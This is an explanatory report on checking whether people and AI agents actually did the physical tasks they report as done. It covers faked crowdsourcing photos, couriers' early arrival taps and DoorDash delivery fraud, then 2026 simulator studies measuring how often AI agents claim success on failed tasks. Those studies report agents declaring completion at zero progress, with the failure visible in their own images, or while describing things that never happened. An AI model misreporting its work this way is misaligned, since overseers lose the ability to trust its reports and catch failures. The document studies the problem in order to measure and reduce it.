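# Verifying that AI agents acting in the physical world did what they report

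## What it means for a completion report to match the world

A completion report is a statement by a person or an AI agent that an assigned task is done or has failed. The overseer, the person or organisation that assigned the task and relies on the report, often has little else to go on. Suppose the overseer is a property manager who asks for a new air filter in a rooftop ventilation unit at an office building in another city. An hour later, the manager receives the message "done". The message is true if the unit now has a new filter, but the manager cannot see the unit.

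Checking the message means comparing it with physical ground truth, the actual state of the thing the report is about, regardless of who observes it. The message has to be made precise before anyone inspects the unit, because "a new filter" is vague. Someone could fit the wrong size, or fit the right size backwards, and still say "done" in good faith. Engineers therefore write a post-condition, a checkable statement of how the world should be once a step or task is finished. For example, a new filter of the listed size is in the slot, its arrow points towards the fan, and the panel is shut. A post-condition also needs a time, because the state can change later. If a courier leaves a parcel on a step at noon and a thief takes it at one, the report of a noon delivery is still true.

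### Who sends the report

The manager's message might have come from a stranger with a phone. Spatial crowdsourcing means paying members of the public to do tasks that require being at a particular place. Leyla Kazemi and Cyrus Shahabi introduced the term in *GeoCrowd* (2012), though their scheme also allowed for unpaid volunteers. Each task in it is a question that someone must answer at a given location before a deadline. *GeoCrowd* describes two ways of matching tasks to people. The platform can publish tasks and let workers choose, or it can assign tasks after workers send their location, the area they are willing to cover and the number of tasks they will take.

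Most of the work done this way since then has been paid. *Spatial Crowdsourcing*, a later survey by Tong, Zhou, Shahabi and colleagues, describes a task as having a location, a deadline and a reward, which either the requester or the platform sets. Its examples range from Uber rides and meal deliveries to Gigwalk, whose workers check how supermarkets display products. Customers depend on the worker's report much more in some of these cases than in others. A taxi passenger knows whether the ride took place, but a manufacturer that pays for a shelf check can't see the shelf and is in the same position as the manager with the filter. The survey dates the field's first work on quality control to 2013, a year after the founding paper.

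The message might instead have come from an AI agent. A tool-using agent acts by calling software, some of which has physical effects, so it could have ordered the filter and booked a technician. An embodied agent senses and acts through a real or simulated robot, so it could in principle have changed the filter itself.

How a general-purpose model comes to move a robot matters for what its reports are worth. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested several arrangements for the AI company Anthropic. Under direct control of a robot arm, the model receives camera images and force readings from the gripper, replies with a seven-number movement command, receives new images, and so on. Models mostly failed this way: on kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the best of them succeeded 5.5% of the time. A model can also write a program, which then turns sensor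 readings into movements by itself. Legged robots more or less force this choice if the model has no ready-made controller, since balancing one in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models managed less than one every two seconds. (The experimenters paused the simulator between commands to test direct control at all.)

The model did best when it was given ready-made skills, which are separate neural networks already trained to walk or grasp. One common type is the vision-language-action model, which turns visual information and instructions into motor commands (Google DeepMind, 2025). The general model then directs the skill, and in the arm experiments it could accept, edit or replace each movement the skill proposed. Commercial systems follow the same pattern. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a reasoning model runs the robot by calling motion models and navigation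 software as tools. Google released a new motion model in November 2026, and Parada (2026) presents it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable.

Each step away from direct control makes the robot more competent but can leave the model with less direct evidence of what happened. A model that issues every movement gets an image after each one. When Berman and colleagues had models steer a four-legged robot through a ready-made walking skill, the models sent speeds and directions and got a camera frame only periodically. A model that calls a skill and gets back the value "finished" may have received no images of what the robot did.

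An AI agent may also report on work done by a person it hired. On RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, the customer or its agent sets the task, the place and the proof required, then reviews the proof and releases the payment from escrow. The proof is meant to be evidence of work, meaning a record beyond the report itself that would be hard to produce without doing the task. An overseer whose agent hires someone this way receives the agent's account of the worker's report, and the agent can accurately relay a report that is false.

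### World, record, inference, report

A completion report involves four things, any of which can differ from the others: the state of the world, what the sensors recorded, what the agent inferred from the record, and what the agent reported. In the filter case, these are the filter in its slot, a photograph of it, the conclusion that the photograph shows a new filter correctly fitted, and the message that the job is done.

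If a worker photographs the unit next door, the picture may be sharp and authentic, but it shows the wrong filter, and the record doesn't match the world. A status field in a database can be just as wrong. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 task listings from RentAHuman, about a third of them posted through software channels, and found 37 with the status "completed". In 35 of those, the listing showed that no workers had been taken on. They conclude that customers can close a listing by hand whether or not anyone has filled it, so "completed" there need not mean that anyone did the task.

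An agent can draw a false inference from an accurate sensor record. Berman and colleagues placed a real four-legged robot in an office and told various models to walk it to a table marked with a blue X. The camera correctly recorded the table's reflection in a glass door, but Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the reflection for the table and set off towards the door. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a small trash can, reasoned that it was out of the way because it lay to the left of a crosshair drawn on the image, and walked the robot straight into it. Some older models missed the table and claimed to be getting nearer to it as they moved away.

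It is harder for an overseer to distinguish what an agent inferred from what it reported. An agent may conclude that it has failed and report success anyway, or may reach no conclusion and report success because the task format requires a report. The experimenters could follow the trash-can error because the model had written out its reasoning, but an overseer who gets only a one-word message can't see how the agent reached it. A report can also be true by luck. If the technician never went up to the roof, but a colleague happened to change the filter that morning, the technician's report of "done" is correct but doesn't help predict whether the technician's next report will be true.

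### An accepted order and a delivered parcel

An agent that places orders gets its records from other people's software, and it is easy to mistake those records for what happened in the world. Suppose an overseer wants a pair of shoes delivered to a customer's front step. The agent sends a request to a shop's server, which replies with a numeric code. The HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor in 2022, defines these codes for the web. Code 202 means that the server has accepted the request but has not finished processing it. The standard calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal". The server may never act on the request, and HTTP has no way to send a later code correcting the first, so the agent has to check back for the outcome. An agent that reports "delivered" because it received a 202 has mistaken acceptance of its request for delivery of the shoes.

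Later messages narrow the gap. Agentic Commerce's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API*, a specification for the order updates that merchants send to ChatGPT, defines six states: created, manual review, confirmed, canceled, shipped and fulfilled. Its sample order is for one pair of running shoes, which has not shipped and has the status "created". Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* ties "shipped" to a physical event, the items leaving the warehouse. All of these updates are still reports by the merchant. The Agentic Commerce specification requires a cryptographic signature on every message, which lets the receiver confirm who sent it but not whether it is true. A merchant could send a signed "fulfilled" update when the shoes are on a neighbour's step.

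Network engineers had the same problem decades ago. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) recall that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. These acknowledgements were never very helpful to applications because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving program could confirm that.

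Checking every link in the chain doesn't help much either. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked data on each hop between gateway computers, which led programmers to assume that files would arrive intact. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old listings. Similarly, none of the shop's software checks extends to the doorstep where a parcel is supposed to arrive.

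### Four outcomes, a silence and two rates

Comparing an agent's report with what physically happened gives four possible outcomes. The agent can correctly report success, report success when the task is not done, correctly report failure, or report failure when the task is done. The second is a false completion report, whether the agent lied, misread a photograph or guessed.

An agent sometimes completes a task without reporting it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a test of embodied agents called VIGIL. A model moves through a simulated house with only a first-person camera view and no signal that an action has worked, and it has to end each episode with a report such as "success", "fail" or "closed". A program checks the report against the simulator's hidden state. W is the share of episodes in which the world ended up as the task required, and B is the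 share in which the model also reported that correctly. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes. In 201 of those, it ran out of steps without reporting anything, mostly because it kept wandering about the house. B cannot exceed W and gives no credit for a true report of failure, so Chen and colleagues count false and missing reports separately.

An overseer who receives no report, or a report of failure when the task succeeded, may order a second attempt, which in the physical world can mean a second parcel. Saltzer and colleagues noted the equivalent problem in networks, where a computer may seem to have crashed when its acknowledgement was only lost or delayed, and retrying the request then duplicates it.

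Two rates measure how misleading an agent's success reports are. The false-claim rate is the share of success reports that are false, and the claimed-failure rate is the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes. If an agent runs 100 errands, completes 80, and reports those 80 and 15 others as done, its false-claim rate is 15 out of 95, or about 16%, and its claimed-failure rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

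| | Actually done | Not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as done | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Reported as failed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the agent's 95 claims of success, 15 are false, a false-claim rate of about 16%. The same 15 cases make up 75% of its 20 failures, which is its claimed-failure rate. The false-claim rate gives an overseer the chance that a particular "done" message is wrong, if that message is typical of the rest. To judge whether failures will come to light, the overseer needs the claimed-failure rate, and 75% is alarming.

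Neither number can stand in for the other, because the false-claim rate also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If *s* is the share of tasks done and *c* the claimed-failure rate, and the agent reports every finished task as finished, then

false-claim rate = (1 − *s*)*c* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*).

Suppose *c*, the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, stays at 75%. If the agent gets easier errands and completes 98% of them, its false-claim rate, the share of its success reports that are false, falls to 1.5%, though it is no more candid about its failures than before. If the errands are so hard that it completes only 20%, the rate rises to 75%. Even if an agent admits 80% of its failures, 79% of its success reports will be false on tasks that it completes 5% of the time. A false-claim rate measured on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to the rate on hard ones, and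 comparing two agents requires either both rates or the same tasks.

An agent can lower both rates by not reporting some of its failures. Suppose the invented agent sends no report on 10 of the 15 errands that it would have falsely claimed. Its false-claim rate drops to about 6% and its claimed-failure rate to 25%, but the overseer now has 10 errands of unknown status, so the number of missing reports has to be given alongside the rates. To estimate the false-claim rate, the overseer only has to check a sample of success reports against physical ground truth. The claimed-failure rate requires the total number of failures, so somebody also has to look into the tasks that the agent reported as failed and the ones it never mentioned.

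## How people paid for tasks at a location have faked them

### Fake photos on a campus

A small study at the New Jersey Institute of Technology has an unusually complete count of faked tasks because the researchers looked at every photo submitted. In *ILR* (2013), Talasila, Curtmola and Borcea had 58 students use McSense, a phone app that paid them for small tasks around campus over about two months. Some tasks, such as logging the phone's position and movements, ran automatically once a student had signed up. Others asked for a photo of a campus event. McSense counted a photo task as done when the picture reached its server in time, so every upload was in effect a report of success.

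The students uploaded 1,784 photos, and the researchers found that 45 of them (2.5%) were fake. The fakes came from 17 people, or 29% of the students. On average, these 17 submitted two or three fakes each, along with many more genuine photos. Talasila and colleagues therefore advise against expelling cheats, because the platform would also lose their good work.

The true rate could be higher than 2.5%, because an inspector can only spot a fake that looks wrong, and the researchers accept that some photos can't be classed as real or fake. The count also doesn't measure how often students who failed to get a picture faked one, because it leaves out those who sent nothing.

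Most of the cheats were among the 20 highest earners. The exceptions were four low earners who had submitted a fake once or twice. To save labour, Talasila and colleagues propose checking doubtful photos by hand only when they come from high earners, on the grounds that those are probably fake, and accepting the other doubtful photos. Their data don't support this, because high earners submitted more photos and so had more chances to cheat, and nearly all of their photos were genuine. Time spent on campus may be a better clue. Students who were there less, according to their phones' location logs, submitted more of the fakes, and they would have had to travel to do the task honestly.

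A questionnaire at the end of the study asked the students whether they had tried to fool the system with photos from other places, and told them the answer would not affect their pay. Only four of the 17 students who cheated admitted it, so asking people would have missed most of the cheats. It is unclear how many of the other 13 denied it, because only 27 of the 58 students filled in the questionnaire. Paying more did improve the work. Tasks worth $2 to $10 had a 15% higher completion rate than tasks worth $1 or less, and their photos were sharper, though a sharper photo can still show the wrong place.

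### Catching fakes by Bluetooth

The researchers designed their scheme, ILR ("Improving Location Reliability"), mainly to catch fakes without having to look at every photo. It relies on phones' ability to detect each other over Bluetooth at short range. Each submission is supposed to include a place, a time and a list of the devices the phone detected there.

1. The system groups submissions from phones that detected each other at about the same time, which in the campus study meant within five minutes.
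2. It picks out the photos whose phones detected the most neighbours, and people check those photos by hand. They discard any fake along with its list of neighbours.
3. If a photo is genuine, the phone must have been where it claimed to be. The system therefore trusts the location of every phone on its list, then of every phone on those phones' lists, and so on until it finds no more.
4. The system goes through the submissions that are left. If one of them claims a place and time where a trusted phone already was, and the trusted phone did not detect it, the system marks the claim as false. If no trusted phone was there, the claim stays "unknown".

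In an example from Talasila and colleagues, people check five photos out of 24 submissions. Trust spreads from those five to another 16, leaving only three unsettled.

This procedure can verify only where a phone was. A student who went to the right place and held a lighter to a temperature sensor would pass. The researchers exclude such tricks from consideration and assume that cheaters have no accomplices to vouch for them.

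On the real data, ILR caught few of the fakes. Only 204 of the 1,784 photos came with a Bluetooth scan, because scanning was itself a paid task and the students rarely did it. As a result, ILR could test only 16 of the 45 fakes, which came from 10 people. It caught four, each from a different person. Talasila and colleagues describe this as detecting 40% of the cheats, which is correct for those 10 people, but ILR caught only 25% of the fakes it could test and 9% of all the fakes.

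The last step of the procedure probably accounts for most of the misses. It exposes a false claim only if a trusted phone was at the claimed place within the same few minutes, which would seldom have happened among 58 students going about their business for two months. The scheme also saves less labour than it seems to. The researchers point out that ILR required hand checks on only 11% of the photos, but those were the 204 photos with scans, so a person had already examined every fake that the scheme then tried to catch.

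ILR works much better in a crowd. Talasila and colleagues simulated 200 people walking around an area of 100 by 120 metres, with their phones scanning every minute and one photo in ten claiming a false location. Checking 10% of the photos by hand exposed 55% of the false claims. ILR could eventually catch 85% when each person had about five other phones in range, but with two in range it never caught more than 65%, however many photos people checked. On the roof with the ventilation unit, there would probably be no other phones.

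### Couriers who reported arriving early

Food couriers in Shanghai gave false times far more often than the students faked photos. Couriers for Eleme, a delivery platform owned by Alibaba, tap a button when they accept an order, reach the restaurant, leave with the food and hand it over. The platform shows these reports to customers and uses them to decide who gets the next order. GPS can confirm that a courier has reached a restaurant on the street, but it is unreliable inside a multi-story mall.

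To find out when couriers really arrived, Alibaba installed small Bluetooth transmitters, or beacons, at 12,109 shops and restaurants in Shanghai in early 2018. *From Conception to Retirement*, by Ding, Liu and colleagues, describes the system, called aBeacon. Each beacon constantly broadcasts an identifier. When a courier comes near, the app on the courier's phone automatically picks up the identifier and sends it to a server.

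Ding, Yang and colleagues, in *Nationwide Deployment and Operation of a Virtual Arrival Detection System*, compared a month of arrival reports with the beacon records. Only 28.6% of the reports were within a minute of the actual arrival, and 19.6% were more than ten minutes early. *TransLoc* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives the same two figures and adds that 55.2% of reports were more than one minute early, a share that includes the 19.6%. The matching figures suggest that both papers draw on the same data, although *TransLoc* describes its sample as 14,743 orders from a single week.

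| Reported arrival compared with actual arrival | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| More than 10 minutes early | 19.6% |
| 1 to 10 minutes early | 35.6% |
| Within 1 minute | 28.6% |
| More than 1 minute late | 16.2% |

The 35.6% and the 16.2% come from subtraction. Yang and colleagues give the share of late reports as 1.6%, which is probably a misprint, because the shares would then add up to well under 100%.

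The platform's rules on late orders gave couriers a reason to tap "arrived" early. Customers see a deadline, often 30 minutes, when they order. If the food comes late, the platform refunds the delivery fee or pays compensation, typically about $1 but sometimes much more if the customer bought delivery insurance. It then charges the cost to the courier or the restaurant, depending on which caused the delay. It decides this mostly by how long the courier waited at the restaurant, which it calculates from the courier's own taps. If a courier taps "arrived" at 12:00, gets to the restaurant at 12:10 and leaves with the food at 12:12, the record shows a wait of 12 minutes instead of 2, and the restaurant looks slow.

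Some couriers also exaggerated their progress to get better orders from the scheduling system, according to the aBeacon study by Ding and colleagues. The app compared reports with GPS, but it accepted an arrival report from anywhere within roughly 500 metres of the restaurant. It also sometimes blocked honest reports because GPS drifted indoors. In one month, 11 couriers complained that they could not report their arrival while standing in the restaurant.

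Not all of the early reports were lies. In a large mall, a courier can reach the entrance several minutes before reaching the restaurant, and Ding and colleagues raise the question of whether entering the building counts as arriving, so the post-condition was vague. A beacon that detected a phone late would also make an honest report look early. These explanations are more convincing for a report that is three minutes early than for one that is more than ten minutes early. The difference between the couriers' 55.2% and the students' 2.5% also doesn't show that couriers are less honest, since tapping at the wrong moment is much less serious than faking a photo.

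How early a courier tapped depended partly on habit. About 13% of couriers had an average error of less than a minute, while 22% were off by more than six minutes. Yang and colleagues compared each courier's errors at street restaurants, where GPS shows the actual arrival, with the same courier's errors inside malls. For 76% of couriers, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore trained a model mainly on the street restaurants and used it to correct reports from inside malls. When they checked the corrected times against beacons at 27 merchants, 60% were within 30 seconds, although some large errors raised the average error to 133 seconds. A platform can therefore get some useful information from unreliable reports, at least as long as couriers keep to their habits.

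Couriers seem to have been more careful about reporting the delivery itself. Ding and colleagues treat those reports as generally accurate because a false one may lead the customer to complain. They assume this without measuring it, but it is plausible, since a customer knows whether the food has arrived but not when the courier entered the restaurant.

### A warning without a penalty

The beacons gradually disappeared as batteries ran out, shops closed and vandals broke some of them. Alibaba replaced them with VALID, a system that uses consenting merchants' phones as beacons. By January 2021 it was operating in 364 Chinese cities.

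With VALID, the app could warn couriers before they sent a false report. If a courier tried to report an arrival that the system had not detected, the app showed a notice. The courier could then tap "Try Later" and wait, or tap "Confirm" and report the arrival anyway.

Reporting improved at first and then levelled off. Before the warning, 36.1% of reports were within 30 seconds of the arrival that VALID detected. The figure was 49.5% three months after the warning was introduced and 50.3% after ten months. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the platform may have contributed. It also judges reports against VALID's own detections, which missed many arrivals. VALID detected about 84% of arrivals when the merchant had an Android phone but only 38% when the merchant had an iPhone, because Apple restricts broadcasting by background apps.

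Ding and colleagues studied how couriers responded to the warnings over three months in one city, using physical beacons and GPS traces to work out which warnings had been correct. In the first month the couriers chose the appropriate button only about half the time, perhaps because they were tapping at random while they got used to the notice. After that they became more likely to override wrong warnings, but also more likely to override correct ones and report arrivals that had not happened yet.

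Ding and colleagues suggest that this was because a false "Confirm" had no downside for the courier. The platform tended to believe its couriers and did not penalise wrong taps, and the notice did not come back after a courier tapped "Confirm". Reporting early could still lead to a penalty if the order ended up very late, by an hour or so, but that risk was remote for a courier hurrying through a mall.

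Reports became more accurate even as couriers increasingly ignored correct warnings, possibly because only couriers who tried to report early saw the warning. Those willing to change may have stopped triggering it, leaving the more stubborn ones to make up a growing share of the responses.

The researchers hoped to use the "Confirm" taps to improve VALID, because a courier who overrode a wrong warning was correcting it. But if couriers tap "Confirm" whether or not they have arrived, the tap is weak evidence that VALID made a mistake. Ding and colleagues are still looking for useful patterns, such as a cluster of "Confirm" taps at one restaurant.

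Merchants also had a motive to cheat, because they could be blamed for late orders. A restaurant that was behind with an order could switch off its phone's signal while the courier waited, and the courier would later appear to have just arrived. The platform received very few complaints about this. Couriers sometimes took timestamped photos to show that they had been on time.

### Deliveries that never happened

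Customer complaints can't expose a faked delivery when there is no real customer. In May 2025 a former driver for DoorDash, an American delivery company, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a fraud of more than $2.5 million. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Delivery Driver Pleads Guilty To Defrauding San Francisco Food Delivery Company* (2025), the group placed expensive orders and used an employee's credentials to assign them to driver accounts they controlled. They used those accounts to report the orders as delivered, and DoorDash paid. The group then reopened the same orders and repeated the process, hundreds of times for many of them. Each round usually took less than five minutes.

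The customer accounts were fictitious too, according to a later announcement from the same U.S. Attorney's Office, *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced*. No customers therefore called to ask where their food was. The scheme ran from November 2020 to February 2021. By February 2026 a federal judge had sentenced all five members to terms ranging from time served to 25 months in prison. An order history that shows hundreds of changes from delivered to undelivered should look suspicious, but the group also had access to the software that kept the history.

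A much smaller case attracted more attention. In December 2025 a DoorDash driver in Austin, Texas, accepted an order from a customer named Byrne Hobart and immediately marked it as delivered. As proof, the driver sent an AI-generated picture of the food at Hobart's front door (Small, 2026, *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*). Hobart found no food at the door and posted the fake picture beside a photo of the real door.

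DoorDash told the news site TechCrunch that it had permanently removed the driver's account and compensated the customer, according to The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas*. Another customer in Austin reported a similar experience with a driver who used the same display name. Two complaints, possibly about the same person, can't show how common faked pictures are.

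Small writes that Hobart's real door looked nothing like the one in the fake picture, while the Daily Dot found the resemblance uncanny. Commenters suggested that the driver could have seen the door in photos from earlier deliveries, which DoorDash makes available to help drivers find the right spot. If they are right, photos taken to prove real deliveries helped someone fake a new one. Hobart was at home and could compare the picture with the door, but a company that orders a shelf check in another city would have had only the picture.

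### Sorting the cases

These cases involve four kinds of false report, and some of them involve more than one kind at once.

The simplest way to fake a task is to report it done without going to the location. The students who sent photos from elsewhere did this, and so did the Austin driver, if accounts that no one came to the door are correct. Requiring proof of presence would expose this kind of faking, but a worker who is present may still not do the task.

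A report can also give the wrong time for something that really happened. Most of the Eleme couriers did reach the restaurant and the customers got their lunch, so an inspector who checked only the result would find nothing wrong. But the false time harms restaurants that are blamed for delays, and other customers when the platform uses it to assign their orders. Detecting it requires an independent record of when the courier arrived.

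When proof is recycled or invented, the record itself is false. A platform can in principle detect recycled proof, such as the orders the DoorDash group reused, by comparing it with what it already has. The doorstep picture was invented, so there may be no earlier copy to find. Someone has to compare the picture with the actual door, or have some other record of whether the driver went there.

Finally, some inaccurate reports are honest mistakes. Couriers told Alibaba that they sometimes forgot to tap or had their hands full, and forgetting would produce late reports like the 16.2% in Shanghai. Early reports are harder to classify, because a courier who carelessly taps in the lift leaves the same record as one who taps early to shift the blame. A reminder can help a careless courier, but it gives one who benefits from tapping early no reason to stop. A mix of both kinds of courier would fit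 VALID's results, where the warning improved about 14 in every 100 reports and then had almost no further effect.

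## How often AI agents report unfinished physical tasks as done

Four research groups used simulators in 2026 to measure how often AI agents report a physical task as done when it isn't. Checking a report takes almost no work in a simulator because the program already tracks where every object is, whereas Alibaba had to install thousands of beacons to find out when its couriers really arrived. The groups' figures for leading agents range from 15% to 82%, partly because they divided by different totals and gave the agents different ways to end a task.

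### Claims made without any progress

VIGIL, the simulated-house test that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, has 1,000 episodes in eight families of 125. The shortest episodes give the model five steps to click on a named object or to report whether a microwave is open. The longest allow 40 steps and require the model to clear an obstacle before reaching its target. The model has only the current camera image and a text record of its last 20 turns.

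The model must end by reporting one of eight statuses, including "fail", so it can always report that it did not finish. The instructions also warn against reporting success just because the scene looks right.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, two of the 20 models, reached the goal in almost the same share of episodes (W), 40.4% and 39.9%. Their B scores, which also require a correct report, were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL's B score was lower mainly because it ran out of steps without reporting anything, but its success reports were more trustworthy. It made 49 false claims of success, compared with Doubao's 353.

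| Model | W | B | False success reports | Share of failures reported as success | Share of success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 225 | 53% | 33% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 353 | 59% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 302 | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 650 | 87% | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 49 | 8% | 32% |

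The last two columns, the claimed-failure rate and the false-claim rate, come from dividing the published counts. The false-claim rate is approximate because it leaves out correct answers to questions about an object's state, where the right report is "open" or "off" rather than "success".

Chen and colleagues also publish a false-report share, the percentage of all episodes in which the agent reported any wrong status, such as calling a closed microwave open. The share was 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 302 of GPT-5.4's 540 false reports were false claims of success.

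B gives no credit for admitting failure, so on most tasks a model loses nothing by always claiming success, and B can end up rewarding false claims. Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every episode had ended with a success report. InternVL's B rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, although such a model would have falsely reported all 601 of its failures as successes.

For ten of the models, the scoring program also recorded progress on the task at the time of each false success report, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on factors such as the distance to the target and the state of the relevant objects. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of the false success reports came at exactly zero, meaning the model had moved no closer to its target and had met no part of the goal. Some of these reports may still have followed a real attempt, since clicking on the wrong object would presumably also score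 zero. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the models misjudged the scene or reported success as a default way to end the episode.

Correct reports, by contrast, came promptly, on average within two steps of reaching the goal.

### Claims made with the failure in view

The models tested in VIGIL had little information about the scene, and several are now old. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came out in May 2025. But *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) found that newer agents with much better views of the scene also report most of their failures as successes. It tested Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Both programs let a model use tools and write code.

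The agents controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tabletop tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance, and setting up dominoes so that they topple onto a bell. They had software that located objects, and they received colour and depth images from several cameras, updated after every reply that moved an arm. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or reached a limit on turns or time. A program scored the outcome from the recorded positions of the objects, and the agent did not see the result.

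Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. Each agent ran 390 episodes, one for each task with each of 13 control interfaces. Claude Code made about 96 false claims in 117 failures, and Codex made about 78 in 110. The share of all success claims that were false was much lower, at 26.0% for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex, because both agents completed about 70% of the tasks. These figures imply that both agents claimed success every time they succeeded, so they usually claimed success whether or not they had completed the task.

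Bai and colleagues then tested whether the agents could have seen that they had failed. They gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra, which had taken no part in the attempt, the task and the last camera images the agent had received before its claim. This judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex was running the same model, so an inability to read the images can't explain most of its false claims. The judge also accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's, which shows that it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

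The judge's figures cover only 23 of the 30 tasks, and the selection favours it. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks on which the judge did poorly because a final image doesn't show the result well, such as playing a tune on a xylophone. They also left out folding a T-shirt, which neither agent managed. On the full set, the judge would probably have caught a smaller share of the false claims from the images.

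The agents made most of their false claims without checking the scene again (69.7% of Claude Code's and 92.1% of Codex's). Skipping this check mattered less because the system sent new images after every movement anyway, so the agent often had the evidence and had even noticed some of it. In one episode, Codex declared the task done even though its closing message mentioned that "one blue domino fell during handling". An overseer might have caught the error by reading the whole message, but not from the status alone.

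### When the agent has to answer true or false

Two months earlier, *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had found that a much smaller share of failures ended in a false claim. The study tested nine combinations of a model and the software that connects it to the robot. Each combination made three attempts at each of 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as hanging a mug on a rack or stacking bowls. The agents had colour images without depth and readings that showed when a gripper finger was touching something. A hidden program scored the outcomes, and only 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded.

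The agent ends an attempt with a single command, "done", which takes a short account of what happened and a separate true-or-false entry for success. Its instructions are to use the command either when the task is complete or when it can't go on.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
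| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' software | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |
| All nine combinations | 491 | 74 (15.1%) | 72 | 345 |

The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks because agents made no claim in 345 of the 491 failed attempts, as the last column shows. In nearly all of these, the agent had reached a limit on commands or on simulated time. Claude Sonnet 5 ended 70 of its 75 attempts without a claim. In the other 146 failed attempts, agents claimed success 74 times and admitted failure 72 times, so about half of their claims were wrong.

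One command could contain a whole program, and agents that relied heavily on programs ran out of commands less often. The four combinations that relied most on programs reached the command limit in 19 of 300 attempts, while the other five reached it in 212 of 375. For every task, Lyu and colleagues had written a solution that stayed within the limits, though their solutions used information that the agents didn't have.

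GPT-6 Astra made a claim about 17 of its 20 failures. It correctly reported 14 as failures and falsely claimed success on the other 3, which made 5% of its 57 claims of success false. For Claude Opus 5, the rate was about 27% in both versions. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worst of the agents that made many claims, with false claims of success making up 19 of its 37 claims.

### Better work without better reports

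Several experiments in these studies improved agents' performance on the task, but most left the rate of false claims roughly unchanged.

Bai and colleagues compared ways of controlling the arm with Claude Code. When the agent sent one movement at a time, it succeeded in 57.8% of episodes and claimed success on 27 of its 38 failures (71.1%). When it wrote programs that combined several movements and checked the scene along the way, it succeeded in 75.6% of episodes but claimed success on 19 of its 22 failures (86.4%). If the agent claimed all of its successes, the share of its success claims that were false fell from 34% to 22%. An overseer would therefore have found the "done" messages more reliable when the agent wrote programs, but would have heard about a smaller share of the failures.

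*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another study from November, shows a similar pattern. Its 22 simulated tasks are long and divided into subtasks. To set up a laboratory machine, for instance, the robot has to place a plate, close the lid, secure the latch and turn a knob. Programs that the agent can't access score each subtask from the simulator's state. The agents had detailed images with depth information and could retry freely within the step and time limits.

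The agents wrongly treated 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted as done, with GPT-6 Astra the lowest and Claude Opus 5 the highest. This is a share of all attempted subtasks, including those that succeeded, so it can't be compared with the 82.1% and 70.9% for Claude Code and Codex. It also includes cases where an agent moved on to the next subtask too early, even if it reported nothing. GPT-6 Astra, with the better of its two interfaces, failed somewhat under half of the subtasks it attempted. If every subtask it wrongly treated as done was among these failures, it made that mistake on a little over half of them.

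Agents sometimes described in detail things that had not happened. In one trial, the part never reached its place, but Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that "the nut is lying flat around the peg base" and took this as confirmation that the part was in place.

Sharma and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-6 Astra on five of the tasks, with ten trials of each. Its average score was 53.5% without help, 73.0% when it studied a recording of one successful attempt, and 72.0% when it used instructions that it had written for itself and revised after seeing its graded attempts. It falsely declared success in 12 trials without help, 12 with the recording and 13 with the revised instructions. The help prevented other failures, mostly those in which the agent ran out of time on a bad approach.

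Telling an agent that an action has failed doesn't reliably fix its reports either. Chen and colleagues reran VIGIL with two extra signals after each action, one for being too far from an object and one for a blocked path. Neither signal showed whether the task was complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 points more often and made fewer false reports. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its missing reports rose by 8.5 points and its B rose by only 0.9. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in more than half of all episodes.

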